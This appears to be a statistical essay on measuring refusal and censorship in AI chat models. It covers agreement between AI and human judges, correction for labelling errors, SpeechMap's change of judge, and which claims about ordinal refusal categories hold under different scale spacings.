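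Linear and quadratic weights both place an evasion halfway between a complete answer and a denial, as a tester does when averaging the labels. A tester who rejects equal spacing can instead score a complete answer 0, a denial 1 and an evasion *s*, and penalize each disagreement by the difference between the scores of the two judges' labels. Kappa is then 0.73 when *s* is 0, 0.77 when it is one-half and 0.79 when it is 1. The choice of *s* matters little in this table because the judges split between complete answer and evasion as often as between evasion and denial.

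The version of alpha for ordinal labels has the same problem, because it measures distance by rank, which depends on how often the judges used each label. When all 200 labels in the example are lined up from complete to denial, the middle of the complete labels is 75 places from the middle of the evasive ones, which is 40 places from the middle of the denials. Evasion therefore sits about two-thirds of the way from complete to denial because the judges used "complete" so often. With a more restrictive set of models, the same formula would place it elsewhere. The ordinal alpha for this table is 0.86.

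A high kappa cannot show that the chosen spacing between categories is right. If two judges agreed on every response, the observed penalty would be zero and kappa would be 1 with any weights. Perfect agreement therefore cannot show whether an evasion is almost as bad as a denial or hardly worse than a complete answer.

Agreement also does not show that the labels are valid, meaning that they record what the tester wants to measure. If two judges both accept an invented biography of Liu Xiaobo as a complete answer, they agree but are both wrong. Marquardt and Pemstein (2017), in *IRT models for expert-coded panel data*, note that experts who rate countries will reliably agree if they make similar and consistent errors. Likewise, the Oversight Board's alpha of 0.964 on a two-way label does not show whether a balanced reply to a yes-or-no question should count as a refusal.

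Marquardt and Pemstein also distinguish agreement from reliability, meaning whether a rater's judgments rise and fall with those of other raters. A rater who always chose a label one step stricter than a colleague's would never agree with that colleague but would be perfectly reliable. A tester could easily correct for that difference, while random disagreement is harder to correct.

### When refusals are rare

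Kappa depends on how common each category is, as well as on how good the judges are. Suppose two judges each recognise 90% of refusals and mistake 5% of other replies for refusals, and that their errors are independent. They agree on 86% of replies from a model that refuses half the time, and kappa is 0.72. If the model refuses 5% of the time, they agree on 90% of replies, but kappa falls to 0.41.

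*High agreement but low Kappa* (Feinstein and Cicchetti, 1990) popularized the paradox that raters can agree on most items and still have a low kappa. When one category is very common, chance agreement is high and leaves little room for improvement, so a few errors can lower kappa substantially. In Li and colleagues' study, the AI judge agreed with the human labels on five features of refusals 96.1% of the time, but kappa ranged from 0.55 to 0.92.

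This makes kappa a poor way to compare judges who worked on different sets of responses. But the low value also points to a real problem. On the model that refuses 5% of the time, a judge labels 9.25% of the replies as refusals, and about half of those labels are wrong. On the model that refuses half the time, only about 5% of the refusal labels are wrong. The errors are a problem for anyone who reads the refusals to find out what they have in common, even though 90% agreement looks reassuring.

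Feinstein and Cicchetti's other paradox is that kappa can be higher when the judges differ more about how common refusals are. This is a worse problem than the first for anyone comparing averages.

| | Both say refusal | Only judge 1 | Only judge 2 | Neither | Refusals counted by each | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 45 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 60 and 70 | 0.13 |
| Second pair | 25 | 35 | 5 | 35 | 60 and 30 | 0.26 |

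Both pairs of judges agree on 60 of 100 replies. The second pair has twice the kappa of the first, even though one of its judges would report twice the refusal rate of the other. A tester should therefore publish the full table of agreements and disagreements, which takes little space.

### What labelling errors do to a score

Errors matter to a censorship score through the shares they change. Let *π* be the true share of refusals. Let *Se*, the sensitivity, be the share of refusals that the judge labels correctly, and *Sp*, the specificity, the share of other replies that the judge labels correctly. The judge will then report

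observed share = *π* × *Se* + (1 − *π*)(1 − *Sp*).

Rogan and Gladen (1978) solved this equation for the true share, in order to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

*π* = (observed share + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

Models A and B from the earlier example refuse 30% and 5% of the time. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would put these rates at 30.5% and 9.25%. A still has the higher rate, but it appears to refuse about 3.3 times as often as B instead of six times. Putting 30.5% into the formula gives (0.305 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 0.30, A's true rate.

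With more than two labels, the tester needs a confusion matrix, a table of how often the judge gives each label to responses of each true kind. Treat judge 1 in the first table as an expert whose labels are correct, and judge 2 as the AI judge under test. The AI judge labels 55 of 60 complete answers correctly but splits evasions evenly among all three labels. In that sample its errors cancel out, and it reports exactly the right shares. Now give it a model whose true shares are 20% complete, 50% evasive and 30% denial. It will report

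- complete: 0.917 × 20 + 0.333 × 50 = 35.0%
- evasive: 0.083 × 20 + 0.333 × 50 + 0.2 × 30 = 24.3%
- denial: 0.333 × 50 + 0.8 × 30 = 40.7%

The share of complete answers is 15 points too high. To correct it, the tester treats the three true shares as unknowns and solves the equations for them.

An average hides most of this error. If the labels score 0, 1 and 2, the model's reported average is 1.06, close to its true value of 1.10. The judge gives truly complete answers an average of 0.08, evasions 1.00 and denials 1.80. Because these averages still rise from one label to the next, a model that dominates another still has the higher expected average if the judge makes the same errors on both. Where the cumulative shares cross, labelling errors can reverse a ranking, just as a change of spacing can.

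Dividing by 0.85 makes the sampling error about 18% larger, and a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 60% each would multiply it by five. The judge's error rates are also estimates, so they add further uncertainty. In the example, the judge labels one-third of evasions correctly, but that figure comes from 15 responses and has a standard error of 12 percentage points.

A judge's errors distort comparisons between models more when the error rates differ from model to model. Suppose two models each refuse 20% of the time and the judge recognises 90% of refusals from both. It mistakes 2% of the first model's other replies for refusals but 12% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes less clearly. The judge will report refusal rates of 19.6% and 27.6%. If the tester corrects both rates using the average of the two error rates, 7%, they become 15.2% and 24.8%, and the gap grows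 from 8 points to 9.6. Only a separate correction for each model, using its own error rates, would remove the gap.

### A change of judge at SpeechMap

SpeechMap produced unusually good evidence on agreement between raters when it replaced its AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, with xAI's Grok-4.1-fast, mainly to cut the cost of judging a model from $9.91 to $0.66. After it relabelled all its responses, the share of complete answers moved from 63.76% to 63.62%, denials from 28.30% to 28.27%, and evasions from 7.30% to 7.45%.

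These are net figures. About 31,000 labels changed, or 5%, mostly in directions that cancelled out:

| Change of label | Share of all responses |
|---|---|
| Complete to evasive | 1.93% |
| Evasive to complete | 1.68% |
| Evasive to denial | 0.84% |
| Denial to evasive | 0.74% |
| Denial to complete | 0.13% |
| Complete to denial | 0.02% |

These figures give a kappa of about 0.90 between the two judges. But 97% of their disagreements involved the evasive category. The judges found nearly the same number of evasive responses, yet Grok gave a different label to about a third of those GPT-4o had called evasive.

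Cancellation across the whole collection does not mean cancellation for each model. The share of complete answers moved by 1.04 percentage points for the average model, with a standard deviation of 1.8. Some models moved much further:

| Model | Complete, GPT-4o as judge | Complete, Grok as judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (Microsoft) | 53.7% | 64.3% | +10.6 |
| Mistral Small | 62.7% | 70.4% | +7.6 |
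| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 82.5% | 74.6% | −8.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B (Google) | 65.8% | 59.5% | −6.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 27.1% | 20.8% | −6.3 |

When GPT-4o judged the responses, Gemma 3 4B's rate of complete answers was 12 points higher than Phi-3-mini's. When Grok judged the same responses, Gemma's rate was 5 points lower.

These are extreme cases, and most rankings probably changed little. But if the shifts for two models are unrelated, the change in the gap between them has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. With about 2,100 independent responses from each model, the sampling error in that gap would be around 1.5 points. The choice of judge therefore adds more uncertainty than sampling does, and a two-point lead could easily disappear under a different judge.

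SpeechMap's developer found that the biggest gains under the new judge went mostly to older, smaller and less capable models, and thinks this judge is more willing to accept a poor-quality response as compliance. Among models whose scores fell, the largest group scored badly with both judges. Anthropic's score fell from 42.9 to 39.3, about 25 times the shift in the whole collection, and it dropped below Alibaba to twentieth place. No other lab's score moved by more than 1.4 points. xAI's score moved by no more than a point, despite the worry that an xAI judge would favour xAI's models.

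The small net shift is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because SpeechMap chose the new judge partly for keeping overall scores close to where they were. Before the switch, the developer tested candidates on 400 responses, made up of 100 for each label and another 100 complete answers to the questions that models most often declined. Most candidates agreed with GPT-4o on slightly under 80% of these. Agreement was lower than in the full collection partly because the test set contained over three times the usual share of evasions.

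The developer then reviewed 60 responses on which the other AI models broadly disagreed with GPT-4o, and changed some of the reference labels. Every candidate's accuracy improved, which the developer acknowledges was expected because the changes moved the labels towards the consensus. A human review of disputed cases is better than a vote, but it misses any response that all the AI models mislabel in the same way.

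When SpeechMap switched judges, it relabelled the old responses and kept the old labels, a good practice that testers often neglect. Readers can therefore tell whether a change in results came from a model or from the judge.

### Whether an AI judge is a stable instrument

An AI judge can also rate the same text differently when someone edits its instructions. Choi and colleagues tested seven AI judges for this using the graded response model. Here the texts being judged take the place of test takers, so *θ* is the quality of a text, and each version of the judge's instructions is an item with its own discrimination and thresholds. The four versions were the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few words replaced by synonyms. The judges rated summaries, dialogues, replies to users and generated images, but none of the tasks involved refusals.

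Before comparing a judge with people, they required it to pass two tests. The first is for sensitivity to wording. For each version of the instructions, they measured how much *θ* varied among texts that received the same rating, and then calculated the standard deviation of this figure across versions as a fraction of its mean. A judge passes if the result is at most 0.10. The second is marginal reliability,

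*ρ* = variance of the estimated *θ* / (variance of the estimated *θ* + average squared uncertainty of each estimate),

which should be at least 0.70.

No judge passed both tests on every criterion. GPT-4o passed both on three of the four criteria for summaries. On the image tasks, all the judges were sensitive to wording, with results from 0.16 to 1.32, even though their marginal reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96. A yes-or-no question about whether a dialogue was understandable had the lowest reliability of all, from 0.34 to 0.53, so simpler labels aren't always more reliable.

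More detailed instructions generally made the judges less sensitive to wording. When GPT-4o got detailed instructions and reasoned step by step, its sensitivity to wording when rating the naturalness of dialogue fell from 0.28 to 0.01, though some other judges became less stable. Moving from a three-point to a five-point scale raised reliability on the same criterion from 0.57–0.87 to 0.91–0.95, and a seven-point scale brought no consistent further gain.

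AI judges can give reliable ratings that don't match human ones. On summaries, texts that people rated higher also had higher *θ* for every judge, though the judges spread them out differently. On the image tasks, marginal reliability was at least 0.80, but the correlation between AI and human ratings was close to zero. On one measure of image quality, *θ* levelled off or even fell as human ratings rose. The judges were apparently consistent in measuring something other than what people meant by quality.

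The design gives a reason to expect this. The same judge receives all four versions of the instructions, which differ by a few words, so its habitual mistakes appear in all four and the statistical model counts them as part of *θ*. An AI judge that always mistook fluent evasions for answers would look very reliable. Choi and colleagues also measure alignment by the distance between the distributions of *θ* for the judge and for people. This can miss serious disagreement, because a judge that ranked the texts in reverse could produce the same distribution as people do. The correlations for individual texts are more informative.

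### Experts with personal thresholds

Political scientists have had to combine ratings of censorship from thousands of people. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) asks experts, usually about five for each country and year, to rate aspects of government around the world. One question concerns government censorship of the media. The answers run from 0, where attempts to censor are "direct and routine", to 4, where the government rarely attempts it, according to CNTI, a research centre on news and technology. The *Digital Society Survey Codebook* (Mechkova, Pemstein and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to censorship of social media.

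Experts may read such a scale differently. Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, therefore give each expert personal thresholds. Let *z* be the true level of freedom in a country in a given year. An expert perceives *z* with some random error, whose typical size is *σ*, and reports category *k* if the perceived value falls between that expert's thresholds *τ*ₖ₋₁ and *τ*ₖ. So

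P(rating = *k*) = Φ((*τ*ₖ − *z*) / *σ*) − Φ((*τ*ₖ₋₁ − *z*) / *σ*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. This is close to the graded response model, with experts as the items and a normal curve in place of the logistic one.

For refusals, *z* is the amount a reply withholds. Suppose a reply has *z* = 1 and two judges both have *σ* = 0.5, but one starts calling replies denials at 0.8 and the other at 1.5. The first will call this reply a denial 66% of the time and the second 16%. If both judges label every model's replies, the difference between the judges affects all the models in the same way. If each judge labels a different model's replies, it looks like a difference between the models.

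To tell whether a low rating reflects a strict expert or an unfree country, the project needs experts on different countries to rate some of the same cases. Most experts know only one country well, so some rate a second one, and many also rate vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary countries. The model also pulls each expert's thresholds towards the average for experts on the same country, and those averages towards a world average, because one person's ratings are too few to fix the thresholds precisely. A refusal tester can easily get the same information by sending one shared set of responses to every judge.

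The model gives more weight to experts with smaller errors. In the data on political killings, one expert rated Russians as most free from such killings under Stalin, and the model gives that expert little weight. That is clearly right in this case, but the method identifies unreliable experts by their disagreement with the others, so it assumes the typical expert is unbiased once the thresholds are accounted for. Several AI judges trained on similar text could share a bias, and the model would then give the least weight to the one judge without it.

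Marquardt and Pemstein (2018) compared such models with plain averages in *IRT Models for Expert-Coded Panel Data*. They concluded that the models do better when experts differ in reliability and in how they use the scale, and are generally safe when they don't. In the 2017 working paper version, the models' estimates on the real data were highly correlated with the averages but much less uncertain. The averages had 95% intervals that often covered the entire scale.

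The researchers also simulated ratings from known values, because real data cannot show which method is closer to the truth. They used 21 combinations of reliability and threshold differences and kept the actual pattern of who had rated which country. Plain averages did about as well as the models when experts were equally reliable or differed moderately and their thresholds did not differ too much. The models' advantage was clearest when reliability varied so much that about 18% of the simulated experts rated in the wrong direction. A refusal tester with a few competent judges who all label the same responses may therefore gain little accuracy by using a model instead of a plain average.

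The model estimates the thresholds instead of assuming that they are evenly spaced. In an example about bans on political parties, Mechkova and colleagues point out that categories 3 and 4 are further apart than categories 1 and 2. The project also publishes its estimates on the original 0 to 4 scale, which is easier to read, but Pemstein and colleagues warn that on this version the distance from 1.0 to 1.5 need not equal the distance from 1.5 to 2.0. The equal units of *z*, like those of *θ*, still depend on the formula the researchers chose.

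Personal thresholds would not have solved SpeechMap's problem. Pemstein and colleagues largely assume that an expert has no systematic bias beyond a personal set of thresholds, but they acknowledge that an expert may use different thresholds for different countries. A judge that accepts garbled text from small models but is stricter with capable ones is likewise using different thresholds for different models. Giving the judge separate thresholds for each model would not help on its own, because judging a restrictive model leniently can produce the same labels as judging an open one strictly. To tell these cases apart, the tester needs responses from each model whose correct labels are known.

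## Which claims about refusal hold, and on what assumptions

Even with reliable labels, or shares corrected for the judge's known errors, a tester must still decide what to claim about the models. Some claims use the labels only as names, others also use their order, and the most ambitious use the distances between them. Models A, B and C serve as examples of all three, and their shares are taken as exact except where sampling error is discussed.

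| Model | Full answer | Key omissions | Evasion | Refusal | Median label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 5 | 5 | 30 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 35 | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 25 | 35 | 20 | 2 |

### Counting one label

Model A refused six times as often as model B, regardless of the numbers assigned to the labels. This claim requires only that the tester can reliably tell refusals from other replies and that the two models received comparable prompts. The Oversight Board's finding that models were more than twice as likely to refuse criticism of restrictive governments is the same kind of claim.

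These claims concern frequency, not how censored a model is, and the ratio depends on which outcome the tester counts. A refused six times as often as B, but B replied without refusing only 1.36 times as often as A (95 times against 70). Ratios of small shares are also imprecise. With 100 independent responses from each model, a 95% interval for the factor of six runs from about 2.4 to 15.

A share also needs a clear denominator. Liu and colleagues asked models to label requests as mobilising or non-mobilising, then counted how often three of the models refused requests that the same model had labelled non-mobilising. The three models refused in 127 of 618 cases (20.6%), with DeepSeek highest and Kimi lowest. Because each model's denominator depends on its own labels, the models' rates may cover different requests. The estimate also combines labels from Chinese prompts with refusals from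 English ones, and Liu and colleagues call it provisional.

### Using the order of the labels

The median label, which requires only that the labels be ordered, is highest for C and lowest for A. It ignores much of the data, yet a small change can still move it. If six of C's evasions had been answers with omissions, C's median would drop to 1, the same as B's, although C would still give fewer full answers than B and four times as many refusals. The most common label, which *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses to summarise graded scores on a single test item, has the same weakness. B's most common label is omission, with 35 cases, but evasions and full answers have 30 each.

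A more informative method is to draw one response from each model at random and see which has the higher label. B's label is higher than A's in

0.35 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.65 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 44%

of such pairs. The first term covers pairs in which B omits key facts and A answers in full, and the other two cover B's evasions and refusals in the same way. B's label is lower in 33% of pairs, and the remaining 23% are ties.

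| Comparison | Higher | Tie | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against A | 44% | 23% | 33% |
| C against A | 52% | 21% | 27% |
| C against B | 49% | 26% | 25% |

These percentages use all four categories and stay the same under any renumbering that keeps the categories in order. The Wilcoxon rank-sum test, a standard test for two independent groups, is based on the same comparison. But the comparison counts a refusal against an evasion as one win, the same as a refusal against a full answer, so a reader who minds refusals far more than evasions may still reasonably consider A worse than B.

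Pairwise comparisons can also form a cycle. Suppose model H always omits key facts, J gives 45 full answers and 55 evasions, and K gives 55 full answers and 45 refusals. J's label is higher than H's in 55% of pairs and lower in 45%. K's label is higher than J's in 45% and lower in 30%. H's label is higher than K's in 55% and lower in 45%. Each model wins one comparison and loses the other, so the comparisons give no ranking. Dominance rules out such cycles, because a dominant model never loses the pairwise comparison and dominance cannot form a cycle.

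One way to force a ranking is to pool all the responses, order them by label and compare the models' average positions. This cannot produce a cycle, but, as with the ordinal version of alpha, the spacing between labels depends on which models are included. In a pool of A, B and C, B's average position is higher than A's. Adding a fourth model that only evades and refuses moves A above B, although neither model's replies have changed. The added responses widen the gap between evasions and refusals, which raises A's average more than B's because A has far more refusals.

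Comparing random pairs of replies can also give a different result from comparing replies to the same prompt. If A and B answered the same 100 prompts, then given their label shares, A could have the higher label on 35 prompts and B on 30, with ties on the rest, which is the opposite of the result for random pairs. A user choosing a model for particular questions would care more about the comparison by prompt, which requires the label for each reply, not just each model's totals.

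The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which researchers often use for matched replies, relies on the spacing between categories because it subtracts one score from the other before ranking the differences, as Syiem and Velloso (2026) point out in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*. They reviewed 94 papers from a 2024 conference on human-computer interaction and found that 319 of 527 tests on ordinal data assumed known distances. Of those 319, 154 were nonparametric tests, which many researchers regard as safe for ordinal data. Counting the prompts on which each model has the higher label avoids this assumption.

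### League tables, trends and correlations

A league table ranks every model against every other, but among A, B and C, only the ranking of C above B holds for every spacing of the refusal categories. C could be first or second for withholding, B second or third, and A anywhere. A tester could publish those ranges, or group models whose order depends on the spacing. Readers might find a numbered list more satisfying, but it would have to give A a single rank, which would depend on the spacing chosen.

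Differences between judges make ranks more uncertain. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) compares two rankings of chatbots by answer quality, one of which was corrected for the AI judge's biases. The rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.80, which means that, if there were no ties, they put one pair of chatbots in ten in opposite orders. The correction was for biases such as a preference for longer answers, not for the spacing of labels. Puzzlingly, models from the judge's own developer gained most from the correction, even though the judge had favoured them.

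Trends raise the same problems as rankings. Suppose A, B and C are successive releases of one product. With the categories scored 0, 1, 2 and 3, their averages are 1.05, 1.10 and 1.55, which looks like steadily increasing censorship. With scores of 0, 1, 2 and 5, the averages are 1.65, 1.20 and 1.95, which looks like an improvement followed by a relapse. Whatever the spacing, the share of full answers fell with each release, and the latest release has a higher average than the one before. Since a model may give different replies to the same prompt, Liu and colleagues suggest drawing several replies to report how stable the labels are. A tester should do this before attributing a small change to a new version.

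Correlations with outside variables change too. Suppose A, B and C have 1, 2 and 3 million users in countries that restrict speech. The correlation between users and average score is 0.91 with the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, but 0.40 with 0, 1, 2 and 5. Three models would be far too few for a real study, but the arithmetic is the same with thirty. If *x* is the outside variable, then

Cov(average, *x*) = *s*₁Cov(*P*₁, *x*) + *s*₂Cov(*P*₂, *x*) + *s*₃Cov(*P*₃, *x*),

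where the *s* values are the steps and the *P* values are the cumulative shares. The correlation therefore has the same sign under every spacing if all three cumulative shares rise with *x*, or all three fall. Here the share of refusals falls while the other two rise, so even the sign depends on the spacing.

### Gaps and ratios of averages

On the usual coding, B appears much closer to A (a gap of 0.05) than to C (0.45). But with the values 0, 2, 2.5 and 3, B is closer to C, at 0.48 above A and 0.38 below C. A tester who treats an omission as most of the way to a refusal might well choose those values. Dominance can't show which gap is larger, because it establishes only which of two models has the higher average.

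The claim that C is 1.5 times as censored as A is weaker still. The ratio of their averages is 1.48 when the categories are scored from 0 to 3, but it changes with the coding. If a full answer scores zero, the ratio must lie between the smallest and largest ratios of the two models' cumulative shares. The three ratios are 80/40 = 2.0, 55/35 = 1.57 and 20/30 = 0.67. C's score could therefore be anything from two-thirds of A's to twice A's, depending on how the category values are spaced.

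Some ratio claims pass this test. For C and B, the ratios of cumulative shares are 1.14, 1.57 and 4.0, so C's score is at least 14% higher than B's under any spacing that starts at zero. This claim is modest but more reliable than a precise ratio from a single coding.

### Whether one model changed more than another

Many studies test whether a change affects one model more than another, such as whether switching to Chinese prompts has a bigger effect on Chinese models than on American ones. Statisticians call such a difference in effect an interaction. For example, the switch might raise refusals from 2% to 6% in an open model and from 40% to 50% in a restrictive one.

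| Measure of the change | Open model | Restrictive model | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in percentage points | 4 | 10 | restrictive |
| Fall in non-refusals, relative to their starting level | 4% | 17% | restrictive |
| New refusal rate divided by the old | 3.0 | 1.25 | open |
| New odds of refusal divided by the old | 3.1 | 1.5 | open |

All four rows are correct, and none depends on the spacing between categories, because the only labels are refusal and non-refusal. Percentage points are the right measure for counting lost answers, since users of the restrictive model lose ten more answers per hundred prompts. But none of the rows shows which model's underlying tendency to refuse rose more.

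The general rule comes from *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978), the source of the earlier objection about memory. If a researcher knows only that recall rises with the strength of a memory, they can interpret an interaction only if it is a crossover, meaning that which of two conditions has higher recall depends on the level of the other variable.

When both models' refusal rates rise, a crossover can be recognised by checking whether one model's range contains the other's. If one model goes from 10% to 40% and another from 20% to 30%, the first has the larger change on any scale that keeps the rates in order, because its change includes the whole of the other's. The ranges 2% to 6% and 40% to 50% don't overlap, so either change can be made the larger by stretching the part of the scale it covers. A crossover also occurs if the switch raises refusals in one model and lowers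 them in the other.

Assuming a shape for the curve can help show which model's tendency to refuse changed more. If the refusal rate rises more and more slowly as the tendency increases, a 10-point rise from 40% reflects a larger change in tendency than a 4-point rise from 2%. But item response theory usually assumes an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat at low rates. Loftus found that knowing only that a curve is S-shaped is no better than knowing only that it rises. If the curve is logistic, the S-shape that comparing odds assumes, the open model changed more.

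In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) call an interaction removable if some order-preserving change of scale makes it vanish. For example, on a 100-kilometre trip, speeding up from 40 to 50 kilometres an hour saves 30 minutes, but the same increase from 60 to 70 saves only about 14. They found that psychologists were still generally unaware of the problem 33 years after Loftus's article. Researchers tend to notice it when scores approach 0% or 100%, but Wagenmakers and colleagues show that it also arises well away from these limits. In *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, Rohrer and Arslan include outcomes with only two possible values among the cases where interactions can appear or disappear with the scale.

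A removable interaction can still be strong evidence. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, a Chinese setting raised refusals from 24% to 86% in Chinese-developed models and from 22% to 37% in the others. The interaction is uninterpretable under Loftus's rule because the two ranges overlap but neither contains the other. However, removing it would require a scale on which the 2 points between 22% and 24% counted as much as the 49 points between 37% and 86%, which is implausible. *Buy three but get only two* shows that the smallest of the three effects in a two-by-two design is always uninterpretable. Here the average effect of the setting is 38.5 points, the average difference between the groups is 25.5, and the interaction, calculated the same way, is 23.5, so it only narrowly falls under this rule. If the Chinese-developed models had refused 21% of the foreign requests instead of 24%,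 the interaction would have been a crossover and therefore interpretable.

The restrictive and open models in the table are a much weaker case, because ordinary scales such as percentage points and odds already give different answers about which effect is larger. Researchers should report both rates for each model so readers can see whether a claim about the larger effect depends on an unusual scale or merely on a choice between two common ones.

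### Metric and ordinal analysis

A metric analysis treats the labels as numbers with known distances between them, as when a tester compares two averages with a *t*-test. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, searched three psychology journals for articles that mentioned Likert scales, which ask people to rate their agreement or a similar attitude. Every article that analysed ordinal data had used a metric model. *Ordinal Models* reports that there were 68 such articles.

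Liddell and Kruschke showed that metric analysis can detect a difference that does not exist, miss one that does, or put two groups in the wrong order. The same errors can affect interactions and trends. Averaging several ratings does not fix them, which is a problem for censorship scores because they average hundreds of labels. Researchers also cannot reliably detect these errors from the metric analysis alone.

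They recommend the ordered probit model instead. Like V-Dem's model of expert ratings, it treats each label as a coarse record of an unobserved quantity, and it estimates one shared set of thresholds *τ*ₖ instead of assuming equal steps. Here the quantity is the amount withheld, which follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* for each AI model:

P(label ≤ *k*) = Φ((*τ*ₖ − *μ*) / *σ*),

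where Φ is again the cumulative normal curve. Many researchers set *σ* equal for all groups. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) warn that ignoring unequal spreads can distort results and raise the rate of false alarms.

In Bürkner and Vuorre's example, 829 Americans said whether the government should fund stem-cell research. The estimated thresholds were −1.25, −0.64 and 0.57, so "probably fund" covered about twice as much of the scale as "probably not fund". People with liberal religious beliefs were 0.31 standard deviations more favourable than moderates. In a related model that let this difference vary from label to label, almost all of it was in the choice between "probably fund" and "definitely fund". Similarly, a change to an AI model could turn evasions into refusals without affecting other responses. Bürkner and Vuorre also describe sequential models, which have a separate unobserved quantity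 for each decision and may better suit the chain of refusing, evading and omitting.

Researchers already use ordered models to evaluate AI. In *Skewed Score*, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) use an ordered logistic model to compare human and AI graders on a scale from 1 to 10. Because the units of the model's unobserved scale are arbitrary, they suggest converting the results back into predicted scores to see whether a difference matters in practice. They also recommend checking the estimated thresholds to see how evenly the grades are spaced.

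An ordered probit with equal spreads cannot fit both A and B, because B has more incomplete answers than A but fewer refusals. A single trait could not fit them for the same reason. If each model instead has its own spread, and the lowest and highest thresholds are fixed at 0 and 1, then a middle threshold of 0.43 and the following values reproduce all twelve shares to within 1 percentage point.

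| Model | Average label, 0 to 3 | *μ* | *σ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.05 | −0.93 | 3.69 |
| B | 1.10 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| C | 1.55 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

The models are in the same order in both columns, but the gaps between them are very different. B's average label is almost the same as A's, while its *μ* is far above A's and close to C's. The mean of a bell curve is also its median, so ranking the models by *μ* is ranking them by median, and the order matches the median labels of 0, 1 and 2.

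The bell curve is a dubious assumption for A, which mostly either answers in full or refuses. The curve has to be very wide to fit so few replies in between. It then spreads A's full answers over a long range below the lowest threshold, as if some withheld far less than others, although no full answer withholds anything.

This can make A appear to withhold less when it actually withholds more. Suppose four of A's ten omissions and evasions had been refusals, giving shares of 60, 3, 3 and 34. A's average label would rise to 1.11, just above B's, but *μ* would fall from −0.93 to −1.59 because the curve would have to be even wider. The metric and ordinal analyses would then rank A and B in opposite orders. Liddell and Kruschke warn about this kind of reversal, but here the ordinal analysis is harder to believe than the metric one.

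The usual defence of metric methods is that they are robust. Simulations going back to the 1930s have found that *t*-tests and similar methods give roughly correct error rates even when the data are far from a bell curve. *The reliability of parametric methods in the case of rating scales* reaches a similar conclusion for ratings, but finds a modest loss of power that somewhat larger samples can offset. These results are good evidence that averaging labels doesn't make the *p*-value worthless. They don't help a tester decide between A and B, since either coding can produce a valid test.

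*Why Ordinal Variables Can (Almost) Always Be Treated as Continuous Variables* (2020) objects that simulations favouring ordinal models usually generate the data from an unobserved bell curve, which makes the ordinal model correct by construction. A researcher could just as easily design a simulation that favours the metric model. Equal distances between categories are seldom plausible, but distances derived only from how often people use each category are no more plausible. The article concludes that treating items with three to six categories as continuous is as defensible as treating them as ordinal, though it does not extend this conclusion to items with only two.

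The article is about factor analysis, which looks for common causes of correlations between items, so it does not show that ranking averages is safe. But its criticism of the bell-curve assumption applies fully to A. An ordered probit model replaces an assumption about the spacing between categories with one about the shape of the underlying distribution, and for refusals the new assumption may be worse. A tester can be more confident in the result when the two analyses agree, although both could be wrong. When they disagree, the tester can usually find the reason in the label shares, as with A.

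### Merging the categories into two

A tester can avoid the spacing problem by merging the four categories into two and reporting the share of responses in one of them, but the result then depends on where the tester divides them. C has the highest share if anything short of a full answer counts as withholding. C is also highest if only refusals and evasions count, with the other two tied. If only refusals count, A is highest.

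Merging therefore means choosing an extreme spacing, in which one step spans the whole scale and the other two have no length. This can be sensible. Someone who needs complete answers has a reason to count everything else as failure, and someone investigating whether a developer blocks certain subjects has a reason to count only refusals. Testers should choose the cut before seeing the results, because trying all three and publishing the most striking one can make either A or C look worst.

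The choice of cutoff also affects how reliable the labels are. When SpeechMap changed judges, 3.8% of responses moved into or out of the complete-answer category, but only 1.7% moved into or out of the denial category. A count of denials was therefore about twice as stable, although it ignores evasions.

Merging categories also hides partial refusals. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* counts only explicit refusals, but acknowledges a "gray zone" of partial ones that may show how models handle conflicting priorities. Publishing all three cumulative shares keeps this information without assigning distances between categories, and lets readers choose the cutoff that matches their concern.

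### Claims and verdicts

The table below assumes that the labels are reliable, the categories are in the right order and the models answered comparable prompts.

| Claim | Further assumption needed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A refused six times as often as B | none | holds as a claim about frequency |
| B's median label is higher than A's | none | holds, but the measure is coarse |
| B's label is higher than A's more often than it is lower, in random pairs | none | holds, but such comparisons can form cycles |
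| C has a higher average than B | none | holds under any spacing |
| C has a higher average than A | the last step is less than four times the first plus twice the second | holds under most reasonable spacings |
| B has a higher average than A | the last step is less than 1.2 times the first | undecided |
| C, B and A rank in that order in a league table | spacing that settles both of A's comparisons | only C above B is secure |
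| Average scores rise with an outside variable | all three cumulative shares rise with it, or the spacing is known | the sign may hold, but the size depends on the spacing |
| B is closer to A than to C | known spacing | unsupported |
| C is 1.5 times as censored as A | known spacing and a true zero | fails |
| A change of language raised one model's tendency to refuse more than another's | a crossover, or a known curve from tendency to refusal rate | fails for 2% to 6% against 40% to 50% |
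| B's *μ* is higher than A's in an ordered probit model | a bell curve for each model and shared thresholds | doubtful, because A's replies are mostly at the two extremes |
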